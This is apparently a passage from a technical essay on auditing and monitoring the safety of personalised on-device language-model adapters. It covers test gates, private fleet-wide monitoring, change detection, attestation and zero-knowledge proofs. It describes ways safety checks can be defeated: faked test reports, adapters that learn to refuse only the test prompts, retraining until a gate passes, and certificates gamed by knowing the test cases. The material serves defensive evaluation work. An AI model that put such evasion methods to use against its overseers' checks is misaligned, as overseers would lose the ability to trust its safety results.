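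Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If prompts come in groups of k variants, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, a common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 12 basic requests in 25 variants each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

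The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so this does not show how closely the tests resemble actual attempts at misuse. Without an assumption about how test requests relate to real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use.

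These limits apply to rare failures, and severe erosion is much easier to find. If badly eroded adapters answer a certain kind of harmful request 30% of the time and sound ones 1% of the time, each refusal multiplies the odds that an adapter is eroded by 0.70 / 0.99 ≈ 0.71, and ten independent refusals reduce those odds 32-fold. The operator can measure the 30% rate only by testing adapters it knows are eroded. Kaur notes that AI companies often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

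If the shared model fails 2% of the prompts, an equally safe adapter will fail about six out of 300, so a gate that requires a perfect score would almost always reject it. The operator might instead reject only adapters with 15 or more failures. By chance, that would stop about 1,200 of a million adapters that are as safe as the shared model. It would catch nearly every adapter with a failure rate of 10%, but only about half of those with a rate of 5%. A false alarm does little harm, because the phone can keep its previous adapter for another night.

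### False reports and familiar tests

An owner who has modified the phone can make it report 300 refusals without running any prompts. *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (2025) has participants test one another's models and reduces the influence of false scores by using past results and giving trusted testers more weight. It leaves identifying participants who submit fake models to future work. Hospitals could adopt such a scheme, but phones could not test one another's personal adapters without sharing them. For phones, a better fit is signed evidence from the hardware that the test program ran. A false report about a personal adapter mainly affects the owner who falsified it, unless the operator uses the reports to judge the whole fleet. In that case, the noise the operator adds for privacy also makes a few false reports harder to spot.

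Even on a phone nobody has tampered with, a test can be unreliable if the safety prompts end up in the training data, because the adapter may learn to refuse those particular prompts and little else. This can happen by accident even in a laboratory. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes checking the opening prompts of its training conversations for test questions, then later finding 763 distinct test questions elsewhere in the conversations. It has no estimate of how many paraphrased test questions remain.

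The operator can still train on safety prompts if it tests the model on different ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a company that fine-tunes models for customers adds a fixed set of harmful prompts to every training run, trains the adapter to keep refusing them, and tests the result on other prompts. The writing assistant could do the same each night, though this would take some extra computation on the phone.

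Repeated attempts weaken a gate even if no test prompt leaks. An adapter with a 5% failure rate has about an even chance of passing the gate described above. If the phone retrained a rejected adapter with a different random seed and tested it again, and the attempts were independent, an adapter with that failure rate would pass within three attempts about 85% of the time. The operator can limit the number of attempts per night or raise the standard after each rejection.

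It can also draw each night's 300 prompts from a much larger collection, so that an adapter can't pass by learning a fixed list. A determined owner can still record whatever prompts the phone receives. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold some test prompts under controlled access. That works for the shared model, which an outside tester can examine on its own computers, but prompts for a personal adapter have to reach the owner's phone.

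## Monitoring many devices through aggregated reports

A gate checks whether one adapter is good enough on one night. Monitoring repeats the same measurement on many phones after release and compares the results with earlier ones. Suppose the writing assistant's gate passes adapters that fail up to 14 of 300 safety prompts, and over two months every phone's expected number of failures rises from 3 to 8. By then, the gate would still pass about 98% of adapters on any given night, even though the assistant had become more than twice as likely to help with a threatening letter.

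The operator needs reports from the phones to detect the rise. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) give examples of what Google's teams want to learn about models on phones, such as whether a translation model translates new slang poorly in one region, or whether people ignore suggested replies that are correct but socially awkward.

### What a phone can report

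| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in test score between the adapted and the shared model | Adaptation has stopped helping | Tasks that the owner rarely attempts |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless test prompts | Safety erosion, or too many refusals | Requests unlike the operator's prompts |
| Suggestions that owners delete or rewrite | Loss of quality | Harmful help that the owner wanted |
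| Crashes and failed training runs | A software fault, or an adapter that does not fit a new shared model | Phones too broken to report |
| Overall size of the adapter's change to the weights | Unusual training data or settings | Small changes that are unsafe |

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes collecting mainly operational signals, such as how fast a model runs, how long the queries are and how users rate the answers. It excludes the text of queries and answers from the records. With these signals, it would be easier to detect that an assistant is slow than that it is unsafe.

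According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), monitors that track errors need the right answers, while monitors that track changes in the data do not but may react to harmless changes. The second kind might raise an alarm every December, when people write greetings. Safety prompts come with right answers, so the operator can track errors on them directly. For the owner's own text, a phone could use a method like D3M, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025). It samples several outputs from a model's last layer and measures their disagreement, and it is designed to ignore input changes that don't harm the model's performance.

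*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) instead has the server compare the weights that each participant returns. That could work for a few hospitals but not for the phones running the writing assistant.

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose every phone fails 1% of the safety prompts. Then a flawed training recipe raises the failure rate to 30% on 0.5% of the phones. The average across the fleet becomes

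0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 30% = 0.995% + 0.150% = 1.145%

Now 5,000 owners have an assistant that fails almost a third of the time, but the average is the same as if every phone's failure rate had risen from 1% to 1.145%, which the operator might reasonably ignore. Oh and Bui call this effect statistical masking and suggest measuring uneven performance by the standard deviation of the participants' scores. If each phone runs 300 prompts, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points before the fault. The fault nearly quadruples it to 2.1, while raising the average by only about a seventh.

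The server can calculate the spread of scores across phones without seeing any phone's score. Each phone sends its score and the square of its score, and secure aggregation reveals only the two sums.

A histogram shows more. Each phone sends a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position that matches its number of failures, and the sum of the rows is the histogram. A sound phone has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing 15 or more prompts, while an affected phone fails 90 on average. The number of phones with 15 or more failures therefore rises from almost none to 5,000. If the gate is working, those phones will have rejected their new adapters, so the operator can learn the same thing by counting rejections.

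### Randomised response

An owner may not want to trust the operator's server with even a yes-or-no answer. Under local differential privacy, each phone adds randomness before it sends anything, so that any report is at most e^ε times as likely with one true answer as with another. The simplest method is randomised response. The phone reports the truth with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 0.731. A phone whose adapter has failed its test reports "yes" 73.1% of the time and a phone whose adapter has passed does so 26.9% of the time, so a "yes" is only weak evidence about its owner.

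If π is the true share of phones with a failure, the expected share of "yes" reports is

q = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1)

The operator observes a share q̂ and solves for π:

π̂ = (q̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With n phones, the standard error of this estimate, its typical chance error, is √(q(1 − q)/n) / (2p − 1). Suppose the operator wants the true rate to be three standard errors above zero. Setting π equal to three standard errors and solving for n gives

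n = 9q(1 − q) / (π²(2p − 1)²)

For a failure rate of 0.1%, q is 0.2694 and 2p − 1 is 0.4621, so the operator needs about 8.3 million phones. If every phone reported truthfully, the formula would reduce to n = 9(1 − π)/π, and the operator would need about 9,000 phones.

Most of this 920-fold difference comes from the false "yes" reports, which make the variance of each report 197 times as large. Randomisation also shrinks the gap between failing and passing phones to 46% of its true size, which multiplies the number of phones needed by another 4.7.

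The writing assistant's fleet of one million phones is too small for this method to detect a rate of 0.1%. The lowest detectable rate is about 0.29%. If each phone reported whether it had failed at least 15 prompts, the 5,000 affected phones in the previous example, 0.5% of the fleet, would show up at slightly more than five standard errors.

More reports from the same phones would make the estimate more precise but weaken privacy, since ten reports at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* describes software that keeps a running total of ε and blocks reports that would exceed a limit. The design also holds back noisy reports until there are at least 1,000. A batch of 1,000 flags like those in the example could reveal a failure rate only if it were above about 9.5%.

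### Adding the noise after the sum

With central noise, the system sums the true flags and adds noise once to the total. One phone can change the total by at most 1, so Laplace noise, which has a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, gives the required privacy if its scale is 1/ε. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4 phones. If m phones have failed, chance variation and noise together have a variance of about m + 2. The operator needs m to equal three standard deviations, so m = 3√(m + 2), which gives m ≈ 10.7. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes about 10,700 phones. Privacy now requires 1,700 extra phones instead of more than eight million.

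However, some system has to handle the true flags before the noise is added. That can be a server the owners trust, a secure aggregation protocol, or secure hardware that releases only the noisy total. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses such hardware. Gascón and Raykova combine hardware with secure aggregation, so that a flaw in the hardware would not expose individual reports. Google's earlier aggregation protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, but the new one needs only one message from each phone that reports.

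Google intends to use the combined system to measure the accuracy of the safety classifiers in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. This is the closest public example of the monitoring that the writing assistant's operator needs, although it covers classifiers, not personalised language models.

Private statistics can already be gathered from very large numbers of devices. *Mayfly* (Yi, Gruteser and colleagues, 2024) reports more than four million statistics from over 500 million devices, used to estimate carbon emissions from travel. Meta's *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* also gathers statistics from large fleets of devices, using secure hardware.

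Mayfly limits the privacy parameter ε to 2 per device per week. Over a year the weekly values can add up to 104, which gives little protection to a fact that stays true all year, such as an owner's illness. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the guarantee applies separately to each upload, but they plan to let analysts define it per person and per week instead.

### When to raise an alarm

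A monitor that reacts to every small rise will often be wrong, and one that waits for overwhelming evidence will be late. The standard method for managing this trade-off is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each observation x, the operator updates a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁) + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of x at the normal failure rate, and f₁(x) is the probability at the rate the operator fears. If the normal rate is 1% and the feared rate is 2%, each failed prompt adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the score and each correct refusal subtracts about 0.01. The score stays near zero at the normal rate, climbs when failures become more frequent, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold b.

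Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, give the standard result. With b = log γ, false alarms occur on average at most once every γ observations, and the average delay in detecting a real change is approximately

delay ≈ log γ / I₀

where I₀ is the average rise in the score per observation after the change. Suppose that, to limit what each phone reveals, the operator collects one test answer from each of 1,000 phones a day.

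| Change in the failure rate | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 3.3 days | 3.9 days |
| From 1% to 1.145% | 126 days | 149 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. The size of the change affects the delay far more. The masked fault from the earlier example would go undetected for four months. If the operator could watch only the affected phones, which supply five of the 1,000 daily answers, it would detect the fault after about ten answers, or two days.

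To make the alarm private, Xie and Zhang add fresh Laplace noise to the score at every step and to the threshold once. Both noises have a scale of 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one answer can change the score. The approximate upper limit on the delay becomes log γ / (hI₀), where h is the smaller of ε/(2Δ) and 1. For the change from 1% to 2%, Δ is 0.70, so privacy adds little delay when ε is at least 1.4. At ε = 0.5, the limit rises from 3.3 days to 9.2 days. Nobody yet knows whether another method could do much better under such strict privacy. The guarantee covers only one answer, so a phone that supplies many answers has less protection.

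After an alarm, the operator needs to know when the fault began, so it can check whether a new shared model or training recipe was released then. In *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026) studied how precisely a change can be dated when noise is added to each data point before it leaves its source. For the same confidence, the range of possible dates widens roughly in proportion to 1/tanh²(ε/2). At ε = 1 this factor is 4.7, the same as in randomised response, because tanh(ε/2) equals 2p − 1. When ε is small, halving it makes the range about four times as wide.

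### A good ranking with missed faults

An alarm can also fail because it tracks the wrong measure. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a simple classifier to detect abnormal activity in medical devices and other connected equipment. They trained one version on pooled data and another by federated averaging across ten simulated participants, then tested both on 22,698 activity records.

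The pooled and federated versions ranked the records equally well, with an AUC of 0.995. But recall, the share of abnormal records flagged, was 0.993 with pooled data and only 0.530 with federated training, which missed 7,246 abnormal records instead of 101. An operator that tracked only AUC would miss the same problem in a deployed model, although the experiment compares two ways of training and does not follow one model as it declines.

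The classifier flags a record if its score is above 0.5. If an abnormal record's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and a normal record's falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the abnormal record still scores higher, but the classifier no longer flags it. Most of the loss in recall was in the medical data, where recall was 0.290, compared with 0.917 for the other equipment. Recall on the medical data varied widely during training, from 0.904 after round 16 to 0.003 after round 19, so testing one version would not have reliably predicted the next version's recall.

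Recalibrating the scores barely changed their order but raised medical recall to 0.990. However, the study's figures imply that the recalibrated classifier also flagged about 78% of the normal medical records. Because 95% of the medical test records were abnormal, flagging every one would have scored almost as well. In a hospital where abnormal activity is rare, staff would face many false alarms.

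The writing assistant's operator could face the same problem with an automatic grader that marks an answer as harmful above a fixed score. Besides measuring how well the grader ranks answers, the operator should track how many known harmful answers it marks at that score, separately for each language or type of phone.

### Phones that do not report

As in Apple's test of speech recognition, the phones that report are not a random sample. Suppose that in a given week, 60% of the writing assistant's phones report because they are idle and charging and their owners opted in. These phones fail 1% of their prompts, while the other 40% would fail 3%. The operator sees 1%, but the true average is 1.8%. More reports from the same 60% would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true average. Without assumptions about the phones that don't report, the operator knows only that the true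 rate is between 0.6% and 40.6%.

The operator can give more weight to reports from underrepresented phone models or countries, but this corrects only for differences the operator knows about. A nurse who works nights and charges the phone in the car may differ from other owners of the same phone in ways these categories don't capture. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. Phones train while charging, so those that rarely report may also have adapted less and lost fewer refusals.

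Missing reports are useful evidence. If 60% of phones normally report and only 45% do after an update, the assistant may be crashing before it can send anything.

Google's newer system reduces one source of bias. Daly and colleagues found that it reached more devices than its predecessor because the server processes uploads on its own schedule, whether or not the phones are still available. It still leaves out devices whose owners never opt in.

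### Finding the affected group without identifying anyone

An operator can learn that some phones have changed without learning which ones. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, keep a separate CUSUM score for each device, add the scores up and compare the noisy sum with a noisy threshold. No score carries a negative value forward, so healthy devices can't cancel out the evidence from faulty ones as easily as they do in an average. With nine household devices, including doorbells and security cameras, the sum crossed the threshold shortly after an attack began. The writing assistant's operator faces two problems that the paper leaves to later work: identifying which devices changed, and improving detection when only a few of many devices change.

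The operator can then split the reports by language, phone model, app version and region. With 20 languages, 50 models, 10 versions and 100 regions, there are a million combinations, so a fleet of a million phones would average one phone per combination. A common safeguard is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size, as *Federated KPI Aggregation with Local Privacy Constraints and Coordinated OLAP Roll-Ups* (2026) does. If the minimum is 1,000 phones, the operator can divide this fleet into at most 1,000 groups. If a fault affects only 300 phones, any group that includes them will also include at least 700 unaffected phones.

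A minimum group size doesn't guarantee privacy. An operator who sees the number of failures among 1,001 phones, and then among the same phones without one nurse's, can subtract to find the nurse's result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding noise to both numbers. Cheu and colleagues plan to add a minimum group size to Google's system, but they warn that fabricated reports could make a group look larger than it is. They consider the minimum suitable only when people trust whoever runs the server.

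With central noise, counts remain informative even when the operator divides the phones into small groups. Each phone falls into only one group, so the operator can publish every group's count at ε = 1 with a typical error of 1.4 phones, and 30 failures in a group of 100 would stand out. With randomised response, the typical error in a group of 100 is about ten phones, so 30 failures would barely reach three standard errors.

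No choice of groups can reliably expose a single failing phone. At ε = 1, any published result is at most 2.7 times as likely when that phone fails as when it passes, and a report that clearly identified the phone would break this privacy guarantee. The gate on each phone must therefore handle faults that affect only that phone, and it can reject the adapter without reporting the result.

Storing a count of the owner's corrections on the phone between reports creates another risk, because a thief or a suspicious partner might read it. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) shows that, under reasonable constraints, a phone can't provide the strongest form of differential privacy against such intrusions and also supply useful statistics.

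### Looking for the cause

Once an operator has found a failing group, it would normally read some of the group's examples to find out what went wrong. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, proposed that engineers read artificial examples instead. Phones jointly train a model to generate examples that resemble their data, with differential privacy to stop it from reproducing anyone's text or images.

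They tested the idea in simulations with two planted faults. The first joined the first two words of 10% of the sentences that a keyboard model learned from, so that "Good day" became one unknown word. Engineers would have seen unknown words increase without knowing why. Before the fault, a second model trained only on the unknown words generated mostly technical terms such as "regex". Afterwards, its most likely outputs included "i have" and "i am", and the spaces inside these supposed words pointed to the fault. The simulation had 342,477 users and a privacy parameter of ε = 9.22, a weak guarantee.

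The second fault swapped light and dark in handwriting images on half of the devices. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users for whom the handwriting classifier worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the generated images made the inversion obvious, even though the characters were crude. But with only 3,400 simulated users, ε was about ten million, which provides no privacy protection. The paper's values of between 1.48 and 2.38 for a population of two million are projections.

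Both faults were common and easy to recognise. Augenstein and colleagues named faults that affect only a small amount of data as an open problem, and the fault on the 5,000 phones in the earlier example is one of these. A generator trained on the whole fleet would learn almost nothing from those phones, so the operator would first have to find them.

Later systems at Google examine the real data inside secure hardware instead. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) use this approach to find new words, a task close to the first of the 2019 experiments. Cheu and colleagues run a language model with four billion weights inside the hardware to sort transcripts from a voice recording app by topic. Analysts see only noisy counts for each topic. Cheu and colleagues also hope to support private synthetic data, the 2019 idea, later.

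Phones running the writing assistant could send encrypted copies of failed test answers, and the operator would receive noisy counts of threats, dangerous advice and other kinds of failure. Because the answers might contain private names, owners would have to rely on the hardware that processes them to keep the text unread, and on evidence about which program it runs.

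## Proving that the agreed procedure was run

The operator of the writing assistant may want to verify three claims about a new adapter on a user's phone, and different kinds of evidence support each one.

| Statement | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The approved training program ran | A statement signed by the phone's hardware | The program has a fault, or the owner fed it harmful text |
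| The adapter is the correct result of that training | A zero-knowledge proof | Training on these messages weakened refusals |
| The adapter is safe | Tests of its behaviour | Requests that the tests left out |

Suppose an owner has tampered with nothing, and the phone runs the approved program on 5,000 ordinary messages. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA training on that many harmless examples can badly weaken a model's refusals. If the same happens here, the assistant writes threatening letters, but the hardware's statement and the proof are still valid because the approved program was run without tampering.

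A proof of training shows that the finished model came from running the approved program on the hidden data. It would also prove the model safe only if the program produced a safe model from every possible dataset, and no known way of fine-tuning a language model does that.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a distant party find out which program a computer is running without trusting the computer's owner. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Designs differ, but a typical exchange has six steps:

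1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
4. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
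5. The processor signs the hash, the random number and the program's public key.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and looks for the hash in a list of approved programs. If both checks succeed, it can encrypt data with the public key, and only this program can read it.

A hash means little until someone has read the program's source code, compiled it and obtained the same hash. The signed statement also doesn't cover the quality of the data, so every poisoner that Ye and colleagues simulated would have passed attestation.

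### Google's system for the Android keyboard

The system Google described in September 2026 uses attestation to let phones control what happens to the data they upload. Daly and colleagues built it on an architecture from *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). Phones upload encrypted training data. Programs in protected areas of Google's servers, on AMD and Intel processors, later decrypt it and train the keyboard's model.

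Each upload comes with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it. The policy contains the whole Python training program and the hashes of the software that runs it. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, which outsiders can inspect. Before uploading, the phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the software of the key service. It then encrypts the data with a key from that service and ties the upload to the policy.

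The key service runs in protected areas on a group of servers and holds the decryption keys. It releases a key only to a program whose attestation matches the policy, so if the hardware works as intended, Google's staff cannot run a different program on the same data. A main server runs the training program and can pass work to other servers after checking their attestations. The keys expire, so if they last 30 days and collecting the uploads takes six, the program has 24 days to finish.

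Staff see only what the program releases and which uploads it uses in each round. The program's author is responsible for making it add noise before it releases a result, because the hardware doesn't enforce this. Outsiders can check for this step in the published code. The key service also restricts how an interrupted program may resume, so that nobody can collect several noisy versions of one result. In Google's earlier system, owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their own phones, but they couldn't verify what the server did.

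Because the server holds all the uploads before training starts, it can spread participation evenly. One English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, which made 32.5 million places to fill. With 11.8 million uploads to fill them, each phone took part in at most three rounds, compared with up to eight in the earlier system. Hiding a phone's contribution takes less noise when the phone takes part less often. The earlier system would have needed 85% more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

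Google also ran a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. An English model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions, and it took three weeks to train instead of two months. Its privacy budget was a third as large, 0.215 instead of 0.641, in a measure called zCDP. A standard conversion gives the corresponding ε for a zCDP value ρ:

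ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · log(1/δ))

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two budgets correspond to ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3, so the guarantee has improved by less than a factor of two in ε.

### Encrypted text leaves the phone

In Google's new system, raw data leaves the phone, not just an update. The data is encrypted and the operator still can't read it, but a promise that "your messages never leave your phone" would now be false. Google's researchers had already redefined federated learning in 2024 to require that participants control their data and the programs that may use it. The definition no longer specifies where the computation happens.

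The change matters most if the hardware fails. An attacker who defeats the new protection could read the text itself, whereas one who broke into the earlier server could have obtained only updates and would have had to reconstruct text from them. Van Overveldt and Ramage say the guarantees of a related Google system depend on the secure hardware working correctly, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known limitations.

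Some of these weaknesses are side channels, which reveal information through traces such as timing or memory use without breaking any encryption. People with physical access to a machine, including a server's operator, can attack it in other ways too. Chip makers also have to patch flaws in the software built into their processors, so Google's policies set a minimum version for it. The signing keys must also stay secret, because anyone who extracted one could sign false statements.

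Writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not resolve the conflict between AI and private messaging. An operator can rely less on the hardware by combining it with secure aggregation, as Gascón and Raykova do for statistics.

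### Safety tests on the server

Google's system can run any Python program that the policy allows, including one that tests the merged model with safety prompts. The writing assistant's operator can already run that test on its own computers.

The program could also test the model on people's real messages. It would search the uploads for requests that resemble threats, let the model answer them, grade the answers and release a noisy count. This would address the mismatch Kaur found between test prompts and real requests. Daly and colleagues report no safety test of this kind, but they name running models on uploaded data as a possible future use.

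Before the phone uploads anything, the access policy fixes which programs can run, so an operator that thinks of a new kind of test after a complaint may need new uploads. But the operator can supply settings and other information when a program runs, and these could include new prompts.

Outsiders can confirm from the code that the results stay private whatever settings the operator chooses, but they can't conclude the same about safety. The size of the training steps could be one of those settings, and it may determine whether harmless data erodes the model's refusals. A public log can therefore be complete enough to verify privacy but omit the settings a safety auditor most needs to know.

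Secure testing could also let an independent body test the writing assistant's shared model without showing the operator the test prompts. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an example, a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite designed to protect both the confidential benchmark and the model's weights.

Google's paper is about shared models, and personal adapters would need a different design. A phone could encrypt its 12.6-megabyte adapter and upload it for testing, and Cheu and colleagues have shown that similar hardware can run a model with four billion weights. But uploading the adapter would break the operator's promise to keep it on the phone.

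### Secure hardware on the phone

The protected area can also be on the device that does the training. Daly and colleagues describe two earlier systems: Meta's Papaya, which uses Intel's secure hardware on the server to merge updates, and Intel's OpenFL, which also uses it on the participants' machines. OpenFL's server checks which code ran on those machines before accepting an update, so a participant can't invent an update or train with altered software, though it can still train on harmful data.

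Phones are getting protected areas for AI. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, introduced one that Google designed to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. To audit adapters with it, the writing assistant's operator would also need signed statements of which programs ran inside it and what results they produced.

The operator could use such statements as evidence of how an adapter behaves. The approved program would train the adapter, run the 300 safety prompts and delete the adapter if it failed 15 or more. The program would sign the hash of any adapter that passed, and the assistant would load only an adapter with a signed hash. In the earlier example of the honest phone, the assistant would never load the badly eroded adapter. The signed statement would be only as informative as a test of 300 prompts, and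 the operator would learn nothing about the owner's messages.

A determined owner with physical access to the phone might defeat the hardware, but for a personal adapter, this would mostly affect that owner. It would be more serious if the operator relied on the same hardware to keep poisoned updates out of the shared model.

### Participants who check the server

Hospitals and phone owners may distrust the server's operator as much as the operator distrusts them. Some methods of private training add noise that depends on the noise of earlier rounds, so the server has to save its state. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that simply moving such a method into secure hardware can allow forking attacks, in which a malicious server starts two copies of the program from the same saved state and compares their outputs. Strict rules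 against restarting would prevent this, but could halt training whenever a machine failed.

One design keeps only a small, short-lived module in the hardware. The module produces proofs of what the server did, and some of the phones selected for training check them. In experiments, the design added a small, constant amount of work for the phones. Google instead keeps the record of the state in its key service. Both approaches protect the privacy guarantee, but the server's proofs don't show whether the merged model is safe.

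Participants can also check, without secure hardware, whether the server included their updates. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) describes a scheme in which one secretly chosen participant per round adds a harmless hidden behaviour to its update. If the merged model shows that behaviour, the server included the update. Later training soon erases the behaviour.

If a server leaves out a random 10% of the participants in every round, and the check never errs, the server's chance of escaping detection for 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. In tests with small image models, the scheme detected omissions over 100 rounds with a probability of 99.99%. On one of the models, it was more than 1,000 times faster than cryptographic alternatives.

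The scheme suits a group of hospitals better than a fleet of phones. It also conflicts with other safeguards. The participant must enlarge the hidden signal so it survives averaging, so a limit on update size like the one in RoFL might block it. A detector that looks for backdoors in weights might also flag it.

### Ledgers

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) records who sent what and when on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can change unnoticed. Each participant pays a deposit, trains, stores its update off the blockchain and publishes the update's hash on it. The coordinator merges the updates and publishes the hash of the new model.

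An auditor can later fetch the stored updates, repeat the merge and compare the hash of the result with the published one. If the hashes differ, the record shows who published the wrong model. The ledger makes a dishonest coordinator easier to catch, as long as the updates are still in storage and somebody repeats the merge. Balla and Lalis make clear that it doesn't prevent a bad merge or stop poisoning.

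With N participants and R rounds, a complete run takes 2 + R(2N + 2) + N transactions. A test with 200 participants and 12 rounds used 5,026 transactions and 145 megabytes of file storage. For 500 rounds with 5,000 phones in each, the rounds alone would take about five million transactions. Stored updates may also reveal private text unless participants mask them with secure aggregation. A ledger would be much more practical for a network of ten hospitals that already trust one another with readable updates, and they might not need a blockchain to keep one.

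### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The proofs in RoFL show that a hidden update is below a certain size. A zero-knowledge proof of training goes further and shows that the whole update was calculated correctly, again without revealing the data or the weights. It needs no secure hardware.

The basic saving comes from random checks. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a product without recalculating it. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of A and B:

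- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2).
- C, according to the prover, has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The 9 should be an 8.

The verifier picks random numbers r = (3, 5) and compares C·r with A·(B·r). The results are (32, 75) and (32, 70), so C is not the product of A and B. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than the full multiplication, and a wrong answer passes only if the two results happen to match for the random numbers chosen.

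Zero-knowledge systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, on numbers that the prover has committed to but not revealed. Some steps, such as softmax (which turns a model's scores into probabilities), don't reduce to addition and multiplication. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA. Its proof covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how each adapter weight should change, and the change itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well a finished model scores on a test. The table compares both with two 2024 systems for smaller models: Kaizen, which proves ordinary training, and Confidential-DPproof, which proves training with differential privacy.

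| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | A training run | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on one text of 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 once per model |

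The hardware and tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough sense of scale. Verification is much faster than proving, taking under four seconds for a step of zkLoRA and under half a second for zkLLMPoT.

If the nurse's phone trains on 50 messages a night, one at a time, generating the proofs for the smallest model that Liao and colleagues tested would take nearly four hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. A phone would take far longer. Checking 50 proofs from each of a million phones, at 1.87 seconds per proof, would take about 1,080 days of computing for every night of training. A hospital with its own A100 could prove a short training run of 1,000 examples in a little over three days.

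Even then, the hospital would have proved only that it followed the recipe.

### Proving a test score

A proof about the finished model comes closer to what the operator wants to know. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, and the trainer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof doesn't cover the training.

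The score can measure safety. For example, the auditor could send requests for threatening letters, each followed by a refusal, and measure the probability the model assigns to the refusal. This test is narrower than reading the model's own answers, because a model that declines in other words might assign a standard refusal a low probability.

Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, but they have not yet used such a proof to certify the safety of a real model. If computing time grows in proportion, 300 safety prompts of 512 tokens each would take three to five hours on an A100 for a model with a little over a billion weights. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, so an operator would have to make sure the phone runs that copy or one that behaves the same. Liang and colleagues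 warn against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

### Valid certificates for bad models

A model can pass a cryptographically perfect audit and still fail in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. A regulator demands proof that the insurer's model decides at least 95% of claims correctly. If the insurer knows the test cases in advance, it can prepare training data that makes the model accurate on those cases and inaccurate on others.

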